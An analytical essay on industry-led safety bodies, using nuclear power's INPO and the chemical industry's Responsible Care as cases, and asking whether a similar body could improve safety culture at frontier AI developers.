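# Industry-led bodies and safety culture at private AI developers

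## Safety culture and what a private body can do about it

Safety culture is the shared priorities, habits and expectations that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it competes with other goals, such as output, profit or a launch date. A government can require equipment and written procedures, but it has much less influence over what a tired manager decides at night when a test is running late. Some hazardous industries have therefore supplemented the law with an industry-led body, a private organisation founded, funded or governed mainly by the firms it tries to influence. American nuclear operators set one up after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and chemical makers, offshore oil companies and British banks later formed their own. AI companies have begun to do the same, including frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose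 models of their time.

### The definition and its origin

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986 in a report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before its meaning was settled, so INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), drops the reference to nuclear plants and covers protection and safety in general. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, lists several other definitions, including "the way we do things around here",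 and finds none that is universal.

INSAG's definition of safety culture covers only good safety culture, so by that definition a careless plant has none. In the ordinary sense of the term, every organisation has a safety culture, whether strong or weak. The ordinary sense is better for asking whether an outside body changed anything.

Chernobyl called for a new term, "safety culture", because rule-breaking alone explained the accident poorly. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a secondary account, the operators put their reactor into a state that virtually guaranteed an accident, yet on several vital points they broke no policy because none existed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, also describes production pressure at the plant. The plant delayed a safety test until late at night so that nearby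 factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the resulting hazard.

### What an outsider can observe

INSAG reasoned that attitudes can't be seen directly but do have observable effects. It expected every operator to respond to its description of safety culture with "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions that operators could use to examine themselves. It did not want the questions used as a yes/no checklist.

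Many of INSAG's questions concern what leaders do when safety causes delays. It asked whether managers use a delay in restarting a plant after a safety problem to show staff that safety comes first, and how often production needs push aside scheduled training. INSAG also looked at rewards, since a bonus that depends only on output encourages staff to put production ahead of safety.

Error reports are another sign of safety culture, but they are hard to interpret. In a plant with a good safety culture, people report even harmless mistakes that they corrected immediately. A low number of reports may mean that staff are careful or that they are afraid to report mistakes, and INSAG warned managers against punishing staff in ways that encourage them to hide errors.

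INSAG suggested testing whether staff will object by asking an operator what he would do if he reached a step in a written procedure that he thought was a mistake. But being free to object helps little if objections don't influence decisions. Kroll and colleagues recount that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. They also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when the rest of the group saw the dissent as a formality.

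Resources are the easiest thing to measure, and they include experienced staff, overtime, and the senior safety manager's standing relative to the heads of other departments. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe development pushes that can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week (TechSpot, *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs*, 2026). INSAG would have considered such hours a warning sign, but a few employees' accounts cannot establish how common these hours are or whether safety staff work them.

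No single kind of evidence is enough to judge an organisation's safety culture, so assessors combine several. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA's review teams watch operations on site, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organisation's record of past decisions. The paper proposes similar assessments for AI developers.

### Culture and written policy

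Hand-washing in hospitals shows the difference between a policy and a culture. Schein (2014), an organisational psychologist writing for an IAEA meeting, describes doctors who did not wash their hands often enough even after persuasion campaigns and rules. Someone then gathered groups of them and sincerely asked why. The doctors cited inconvenience and lost time, and hospitals responded by installing hand-washing dispensers in many more places. The doctors had known the rule all along, but they didn't follow it because they shared a sense that a few minutes mattered more, which nobody could have learned from reading the rule.

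Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which ties stated model capabilities or risks to stated safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75 per cent for a strong risk culture because its framework mentions "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff. Because the study grades documents, its score can't show whether staff actually work this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and says auditors should find out whether a company actively looks for "latent pathogens" and "error traps" before they cause an incident.

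Former safety staff at OpenAI have criticised its safety culture. David Robinson led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He helped draft its safety framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches. He left and published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026, concluding that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", to culture, in a passage reprinted in Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training when it needs to. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team there, said on leaving in 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a workforce,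 but Robinson knew the policy from the inside and his complaint was about culture instead.

Kroll and colleagues caution against treating culture as something one can install, like an operating system. An outside body cannot install it either, but it can change what leaders hear, whom they compare themselves with and what consequences they face for neglect.

### Why rivals might pay, and why they might not

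One firm's accident can hurt its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the risks of rare, heavily publicised AI disasters are largely collective, because the public would blame the whole industry for them. If so, each developer has a stake in how carefully the others work.

A hypothetical example shows how large the firms' shared stake in safety can be and why none of them acts on it. In an industry of six firms, a disaster at any one would cost every firm $2bn in lost business and new restrictions. One firm can spend $50m on a safety measure that cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The measure would save that firm an expected $20m (one per cent of $2bn), leaving it $30m worse off. The expected saving across all six firms would be $120m, far more than the $50m cost. Each firm would therefore like the others to adopt the measure, but has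 no financial reason to adopt it alone.

Now suppose that each firm can adopt the measure and that the reductions in risk add up.

| Firms that adopt | Net result for each adopter | Gain for each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$30m | $20m |
| 2 | −$10m | $40m |
| 3 | +$10m | $60m |
| 5 | +$50m | $100m |
| 6 | +$70m | (none left) |

A body can close the gap by having the six firms exchange promises instead of deciding separately. Each firm adopts the measure on condition that the others do, and the body checks that they have. Each firm ends up $70m better off, less the cost of running the body.

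The last column shows the incentive to free ride, which means taking the reputation or protection that a group provides without bearing the cost of the conduct it asks for. If five firms adopt the measure, the sixth gains $100m by staying out and only $70m by joining. This $30m difference is the same at every group size, so without a penalty members leave until three remain. None of those three leaves, because the other two would then lose money and give up the measure, and the leaver would get nothing. Three firms then bear the cost for all six. A firm can also join, display its membership and quietly skip the measure, which is worse because outsiders now trust it. Uptake therefore has to mean the extent to which firms both join the body and change their practice as it asks. To keep all six firms following the measure, the body must be able to detect any firm that skips it and make skipping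 it cost more than $30m.

Even a body that manages this considers only its members' losses. Suppose the disaster also costs the public $20bn. The same one-point reduction is then worth $120m to the industry and $320m to society as a whole, including the firms. If a measure that achieves it costs $150m, firms acting purely in their joint interest would reject it, even though its benefit to society exceeds its cost.

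Another motive for rivals is to keep regulators away. Kroll and colleagues describe a long dispute about this motive. Supporters say that an industry that creates risk has reason to regulate itself, because doing so wins legitimacy and preserves its autonomy. Critics answer that firms use voluntary codes to delay or weaken oversight while leaving their core practices unchanged. Kroll and colleagues themselves hold that where safety conflicts with both the short-term and the long-term interests of a firm, binding rules must come from outside. This is the case for a public backstop, a government regulator or law that can act when the private body fails or a member ignores it. A backstop also changes the firm's incentives in the example, because it can impose the missing $30m penalty.

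### The tools

In a peer review, a team that includes experienced staff from other firms in the industry examines one firm's practices. The team watches people work, reads records, talks to staff at several levels and reports to management. Someone who does the same job elsewhere knows which shortcuts are tempting. Reviewers also take ideas back to their own firms, and INSAG valued outside experts partly because they provide "a basis for emulation". But a reviewer whose own firm will be reviewed next year has a reason to be lenient, and companies that compete on technical knowledge may not want to let each other's engineers in.

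Board-level engagement means dealing directly with a firm's chief executive or board through private reports, ratings or meetings. This bypasses managers who soften bad news on its way up. According to Kroll and colleagues, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. A body with direct access to the directors could show them such a finding. It cannot make them prefer caution to growth, though a private rating that places the firm below its rivals may embarrass them.

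A staff survey is more informative when every member uses the same questions. A board learns little from hearing that 70 per cent of its firm's employees say they can raise concerns without fear, unless it also knows that the figure at comparable firms is 85, which tells it that something is wrong. But staff can only report what they notice, and culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously", as Caroline Pike of the IAEA says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. Managers also have a motive to coach the answers once their standing depends on the score. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Schein's remedy, which is to look for places where conduct differs from stated values and ask what drives the conduct.

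Serious accidents are rare, so a firm learns slowly from its own experience. Under incident sharing, each firm reports accidents and near misses to the body, which removes identifying details, works out the causes and sends the lessons to all members. If six firms each have two near misses a year, each firm can learn from twelve instead of two. Reporting is risky for the firm that does it, because a candid account could reach a court, a newspaper or a competitor. Aviation and medicine have protected-reporting schemes for this reason.

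The body can write standards that describe good practice. In certification, someone checks a firm against those standards and issues a certificate that customers and insurers can use. Standards make firms' promises comparable, which the bargain among the six firms needs. They work best where people agree on what to measure, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that safety goals in AI may be ambiguous and the models opaque. Paperwork is also the easiest thing for a firm to produce without changing what it does. Kroll and colleagues borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for documentation that has become disconnected from decisions.

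Exclusion is an industry body's last resort. It is a weak penalty if membership brings no contracts, cheaper insurance or lighter inspection. It also means the body can no longer use its other tools on the worst performer. Competition law limits how far companies may act together against a competitor, which is one reason the strongest private enforcers tend to work under a government regulator. One example is FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

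### Who belongs, and why anyone would listen

The membership of an industry-led body can vary in several independent ways. It may include every firm that could cause a disaster or only those willing to join, and a firm's absence matters more if that firm is the most reckless. Members may be similar, or they may range from giants to start-ups that would be ruined by a measure the giants could absorb. Customers, unions, academics or campaigners may also have seats. Votes may depend on seats or on money, and if they depend on money, a few members can control a body with a wide membership.

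A body's composition affects its legitimacy, the belief among members or outsiders that it has a right to be heeded. Legitimacy comes partly from who takes part and how they decide, and partly from what the body achieves. A closed group of engineers may talk frankly and make real improvements but look like a cartel to the public, while a forum that represents every interest may command respect and change nothing. Outsiders can also be given seats without really participating. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of American AI companies in which consultation of outsiders mostly began late, served to collect commercially relevant concerns, and rarely included non-users affected by the products.

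A new industry body has no achievements yet, so its credibility depends on who takes part. Where disasters are rare, this may remain true for a long time. If the yearly chance of a disaster falls from three per cent to two, the expected number over a decade falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and no observer could detect the difference by counting disasters. People evaluating such bodies therefore use smaller incidents, inspection findings and surveys instead.

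Those measures are subject to the selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined. Suppose three firms with one incident a year each join a body, three with two a year each stay out, and no firm changes anything. Members then have half the incident rate of non-members, though the body had no effect. The bias can also run the other way if firms with poor records join to deflect criticism. Comparing how each group's incident rate changed after the body began is better than comparing the rates themselves, but it can still mislead, since firms often join after an accident, when regulators and insurers are also pressing them to improve. If every firm belongs, there are no non-members to compare them with.

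Five questions make one body comparable with another, whether its members run reactors or train AI models:

1. Who belongs to it?
2. Who governs it, and who pays?
3. What tools does it use?
4. What happens to a member that does badly?
5. What evidence is there that members behave differently because of it?

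## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted stricter federal rules, but it addressed its first recommendation to the industry, which it said "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, two months after the commission's report, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's official inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes INPO's methods in detail because the inquiry was considering INPO as a model for offshore drilling. INPO's own account is the last part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission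 (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026.

Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. INPO has 22 members today, down from 27 in about 2007. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from that time described the industry as having given INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual companies. Chief executives of member companies sit on the board with INPO's own chief executive and approve the dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a company has. Dues supply most of INPO's budget of about $110m a year, which is a little over $1m for each American reactor. Between 10 and 15 outsiders, including educators, scientists and finance specialists, sit on a council that can only advise. INPO does not lobby for or publicize nuclear power, because its leaders think that would damage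 its credibility.

### Why every operator joined

The best-known study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains the institute by the utilities' dependence on one another. A well-run company's investment depended on the worst-run plant in the country. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The book says, in a passage that the Oil Spill Commission quotes, that the industry afterwards united "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

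The companies also had a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability for nuclear accidents, every reactor owner must contribute to compensation once the damaged plant's own liability cover runs out. In *Why is INPO far more effective than*, an opinion piece scornful of the NRC, Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it drove the utilities to found INPO. But the Act caps each owner's contribution, so fear that another accident would end the industry probably motivated the utilities more than the compensation they might owe.

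Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A utility that stayed out would save its dues but might lose its insurance, which makes free riding far less attractive than it was for the firms that stayed out in the six-firm example.

### One evaluation from start to finish

When the Oil Spill Commission studied INPO in 2010, INPO was inspecting each of 66 nuclear sites every 24 months with teams of about 20 people. Roughly a third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were utility employees who joined for that one inspection. Those who joined for a single inspection could not inspect their own company.

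INPO still borrows many of its staff from the industry. It has about 305 permanent employees and about 70 on long-term loan, and it expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. It also matches industry salaries for its permanent staff, which few government inspectorates can do.

An evaluation took five or six weeks. The team spent the first two analysing data that the plant had sent in advance. It then spent two weeks on site, watching operators, maintenance crews and engineers at work and looking for problems that crossed departments, such as a failure to correct known faults. The evaluators also watched control-room crews work through simulated emergencies and, when the timing allowed, a reactor starting up or shutting down.

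The evaluators compare what they see with written performance objectives, which now cover 15 areas, and with what they know of the best plants. They don't use a checklist, because INPO thinks checklists encourage box-ticking. They examine safety culture throughout and discuss it with the utility's chief executive at the end. INPO describes some of what they tell the chief executive as intuitive. It wants executives to hear about a possible weakness before it affects the plant's results.

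After the visit, the team spent about a week on internal review and writing, and perhaps another week going over the result with INPO's president. The plant received an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010, about 40 per cent of grades were 1s, another 40 to 50 per cent were 2s, and 10 to 15 per cent were 3s or 4s.

The chief executive hears the result at an exit meeting, and the other chief executives hear it later. According to the Oil Spill Commission, INPO's president tells the heads of the utilities the grade of every site in a private room at the annual conference. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO names only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. Michael Morris, chairman of a company that owned a nuclear plant, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety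 Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that there was "no question" that chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success.

A plant that gets a poor grade must document how it will fix each problem. INPO follows up, and other utilities may lend the plant experienced people. If the company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and, if necessary, to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO has no legal power to close a plant. The Oil Spill Commission wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but in the 1980s the NRC did not order Peach Bottom to close until more than a year after INPO had given it a 5.

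Since 2021 INPO has inspected its best performers more lightly. A full team of 18 to 25 people now comes for a peer review under the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body the industry formed after Chernobyl. Midway between those reviews, a team of four visits, and INPO adds people if the plant's record calls for it. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's performance data, with one person responsible for about six sites, and can step in if they see signs of decline.

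### The insurer, the regulator and secrecy

Claims Journal attributed INPO's success to active chief executives and a critical but private review process, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. That seems to give peer pressure too much credit, because executives who dislike being embarrassed in front of colleagues also have to consider their insurers and regulators.

The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that covers utilities for damage to their plants, decontamination and interruptions to power production. It charges lower premiums for sites with top INPO grades. It also requires policyholders to be active members of INPO, or to notify NEIL promptly and show how they will obtain equivalent oversight. When the Oil Spill Commission reported, no utility had ever left INPO, and the Commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss withdrawing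 cover from any that did. In 2010 NEIL's staff could look at the grades in INPO's office but received no copies. Members have since authorised INPO to make copies of its evaluation reports available to NEIL.

The Commission called this a "tremendous financial incentive" without saying how large the discount was. The possible loss of cover is probably the stronger incentive, because the membership requirement makes it hard to avoid being graded at all, while the discount only rewards a better grade.

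The NRC inspects plants for compliance with federal rules, while INPO evaluates them against standards that often go further. If INPO finds a violation of the rules, it tells the utility and makes sure the NRC is informed if the utility does not report it. A utility that ignores INPO therefore risks scrutiny from the NRC, which can fine it or shut down its reactors.

That backstop may change. An executive order directs the NRC to revise its reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and NRC staff have asked the commissioners to approve changes meant to focus inspectors' time on matters more important to safety. Lighter federal inspection could make INPO's evaluations more important or easier to ignore.

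INPO removes plant names from the lessons it circulates. Members may not distribute its reports outside their own organisations and are expected to keep its documents out of litigation. INPO justifies this secrecy by arguing that plant staff will talk frankly only if they trust it to keep what they say private and use it constructively. This is plausible, since evaluators often rely on someone to point them to a problem.

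This arrangement disadvantages the public. People living near a reactor can't see its INPO grade, although INPO has charitable status on the ground that it "relieves the burden of Government". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and it has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO has great legitimacy among its members, but outsiders must take its work largely on trust. They have no good way to check these criticisms, because the evidence is in the confidential reports.

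### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant that Philadelphia Electric ran in Pennsylvania, was a test of what INPO could do about managers who would not listen. The Oil Spill Commission treated it as the case that established INPO's power in the industry, but the chronology is less flattering to INPO. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out that chronology in a private letter to a committee of the utility's board in January 1988, and the utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded a copy to the NRC.

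In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive they were worried about supervision and support from headquarters. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert says INPO identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance. Managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so INPO sent the chief executive another letter, and in April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to speak privately with the company's two most senior executives.

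The regulator, the NRC, was coming to the same view. In June 1986 it proposed a $200,000 penalty over a series of operator errors, which it took as signs of complacency. That autumn INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to a 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The Oil Spill Commission says INPO's concerns prompted the order. But *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), a paper by the NRC's executive director, says the agency acted on information it received that month, after its investigators confirmed that operators sometimes slept or left the control room unattended.

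According to Pate's chronology, INPO first heard in May, from the company, that essentially all the control-room operators were alleged to have slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. INPO's evaluators had recognised a bad culture more than two years earlier, but nothing in the chronology suggests that they knew how bad it had become on the night shift.

Pate first briefed the board's nuclear committee, at its request, in August 1987, two years and eight months after INPO's first warning and five months after the shutdown. He told the directors that the recovery plan might well win the NRC's permission to restart, but that the company's basic approach to managing nuclear plants "has not changed, and is unlikely to change noticeably".

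The executives kept resisting:

- In September they told the NRC's commissioners that the problems lay mainly at the plant and not at headquarters. The chairman's public rebuke was the strongest his spokesman had ever heard him give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO evaluated the plant again that month and gave it another 5.
- In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.
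- In December the company refused to let INPO see its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted. The files contained worse than the company had disclosed, including an account of everyone in the control room being asleep at once.

Austin told the NRC that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues", but said that senior management accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response. According to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), he resigned on 3 February 1988, after INPO's criticism became public. The Oil Spill Commission reports that several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (October 1988) listed the failure of corporate management among the reasons for the shutdown, which supports Pate's diagnosis.

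Board-level engagement did work at Peach Bottom, but it came late and was greatly helped by outside pressure. When the directors listened to Pate, their plant was already idle and the NRC controlled its restart. The shutdown cost the company about $250m, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO had achieved little before the shutdown, when it had only private meetings and letters to the chief executive. Its present policy allows it to approach the board of an unresponsive member, but its ordinary briefings to boards still require an invitation.

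### Davis-Besse

INPO missed the trouble at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whereas at Peach Bottom it had seen the trouble but could not get managers to act. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure at that spot.

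INPO regularly evaluated the plant while the corrosion was under way, and the NRC had inspectors at the site. Rust and boric acid, both signs of the damage, had repeatedly clogged coolers and filters near the reactor, but staff had cleaned them without tracing the material to its source. A visiting team that watches people work and studies performance data can easily miss such damage, especially if the plant's staff have come to regard the symptoms as routine.

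In 2003 INPO began special review visits after leaking borated water had corroded reactor components in several cases. In 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. INPO's other technical reviews also followed equipment failures. It began visits on steam generators in 1996, after leaks and ruptures throughout the 1980s, and visits on main generators in 2004, after failures had doubled in four years. Reviews prompted by past failures are a reasonable way to stop a known fault from recurring elsewhere, but they give less protection against faults that nobody has yet looked for.

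The lighter inspections that INPO introduced in 2021 carry some risk for the same reason. They give evaluators more time for weak plants, but INPO has to identify those plants from the data, and Davis-Besse kept generating power while its reactor lid corroded.

### The record since 1979

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years, according to Claims Journal. At the end of 2024 the median capability factor, a related measure of how much power a plant can produce, was above 93 per cent. The Oil Spill Commission adds that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level.

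The regulator also put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. However, INPO admits that the industry's goal of halving consequential events from their 2021 level is proving difficult. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

These figures can't show how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The presidential commission called for both stricter regulation and self-policing, and the NRC has inspected the same plants over the same years. Owners also had commercial reasons to improve, because an idle reactor earns nothing. And the average rises whenever a poor plant closes for good, even if no other plant improves.

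In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities "the bulk of the credit" and names INPO as a contributor alongside a research institute, a trade association and NEIL.

Individual recoveries are no easier to interpret. The electrical workers' union IBEW says Arkansas Nuclear One's grade went from a 3 to a 1 in two years, and credits better relations between managers and staff. But the NRC had also placed the plant under intensified inspection, and a plant with an unusually bad grade will often do better next time whatever anyone does.

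A more informative study would compare how quickly plants with similar NRC findings but different INPO grades improved. Researchers would need the grades, which INPO keeps confidential. Confidentiality may make INPO's evaluations more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out how well they work.

The case for INPO therefore rests more on how it works than on the totals, and I would not put a number on its effect. Its evaluators found serious weaknesses at Peach Bottom early, and its members face real consequences if they leave. Utilities also lend it hundreds of people a year, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it was useless.

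### An INPO for AI developers

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few enough leading developers that their chief executives could meet in one room, and the developers share a reputation, as the utilities did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes an insurer for them that would be much like NEIL.

It first notes that a firm may take less care when someone else pays for the damage. Insurers reduce harm overall only if their inspections, conditions and pricing more than make up for this. They have the most scope to do so where firms had poor incentives before they were insured. Suppose a developer with $100bn in assets could cause $1tn of damage. It can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $900bn. An insurer that had to pay part of that sum would have a reason to demand more care.

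The paper, by Cristian Trout, finds other poor incentives in the AI industry, including a race for market share that may decide whether a firm survives, safety research that benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and overconfidence in young companies. Trout does not expect the market to produce a suitable insurer unaided. The paper recommends a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, designed to encourage one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and to stop developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, but acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to gain customers or encouraged box-ticking.

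An insurer might have less leverage over AI developers than NEIL has over utilities. NEIL covers the utility's own plant, and a utility has good reason to insure an expensive reactor. A serious AI accident might leave the developer's computers undamaged and mostly harm other people. The developer's loss would then depend on lawsuits, which are hard to predict and price, so it might see little need for insurance unless the law required it. If developers did not need the cover, an insurer could not get them to join a safety body by making membership a condition of it.

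Competition can also discourage companies from cooperating. In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so an engineer on loan to another company revealed little of commercial value. Some of INPO's members now compete, but they still share operating experience while keeping power-market data to themselves, so competition alone need not prevent cooperation.

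A reviewer visiting an AI developer may want to know how the company trains and tests its models, which is much of what it competes on. Reviewers from rival firms could more safely look at how staff raise concerns, who can stop a launch and what happened the last time someone tried. People who won't be returning to a competitor would have to do the more sensitive technical reviews.

A body for AI developers would also lack a counterpart to the NRC, since no American agency licenses the training or release of frontier models. Fines under an ordinary safety law would give developers some reason to listen, but Philadelphia Electric changed too little after a proposed fine in 1986 and replaced its leaders after the NRC had closed the plant. Before March 1987, INPO gave accurate warnings that the company's chief executive was free to disregard, and a private AI body without a regulator behind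 it would be in roughly the same position.

There is also no agreement yet on what a good grade would mean. INPO's evaluators visit fixed sites that use a few known designs, whereas AI systems change quickly and developers disagree about which risks matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which covers 43 works, reports that critics of nuclear models for AI cite these differences and AI's many uses. It responds that learning why a nuclear policy would fail in AI is itself useful.

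Judging by INPO's history, the lack of settled practice looks like the easiest obstacle to remove. According to the Oil Spill Commission, INPO established its own inspection process a few years after its founding, once it had studied what to inspect and how. AI developers could start the same way, by exchanging incident reports and lending staff for narrow reviews, and wait to assign grades until they had agreed on what to grade. They would have to do this without the backing of a licensing regulator, and each would fear losing ground to the others because of the time it spent.

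## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association launched Responsible Care the next year, according to *Measuring and Controlling Sustainability*, and associations in other countries copied it. Britain's chemical association adopted it in 1989, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000), and the American association adopted it the same year. By 2000, versions existed in 45 countries. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe the programme as an attempt at "a fundamental change in corporate culture".

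The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care because the whole industry's reputation was sinking. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. Jennifer Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, finds such codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or regard as inherently unsafe.

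### What joining required

Every member of the American association had to adopt Responsible Care, but most chemical firms were not members. Of about 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's data, 130 belonged in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

Executives of chemical firms sat on the association's board. The association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it still lobbied for them, whereas INPO does not lobby for the utilities. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that trade associations need the support of voluntary members to survive. This gives the associations a reason not to expel members.

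The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbours. They required firms to adopt the practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a firm could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

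Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association expected continued progress but let companies "move at the pace that's right for them". *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) describes quarterly regional meetings at which the heads of leading firms pressed their laggard counterparts to follow the codes. From 1996, members could also volunteer for a peer review. The reviewers looked at whether a firm had suitable management systems, not at how much it emitted or whether it broke the law, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

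The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the programme's requirements, but it had not expelled anyone when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains this leniency.

### Members' pollution

King and Lenox carried out the best-known test of the programme. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which American plants must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and each narrow branch of the industry, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its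 plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

From 1990 to 1996 members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. That estimate controls for the firm's size, how well known it was, its existing pollution and how polluting its branch of the industry was. To remove constant differences between firms that they couldn't measure, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. Members still did worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This second test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

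A third test in the same paper gets less attention but is more informative, because it compares the two groups before and after the programme began. From 1987 to 1989, the association's members and other firms cut emissions at about the same rate. After 1990, the yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. In the plant-level estimates, it rose by about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. The difference is statistically significant in both cases, even when King and Lenox compare each firm or plant with itself. They suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto the firms that had not joined. But three years is a short baseline, and they had to estimate plant sizes for those years.

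The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and the findings above do not mean that members' pollution grew. Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

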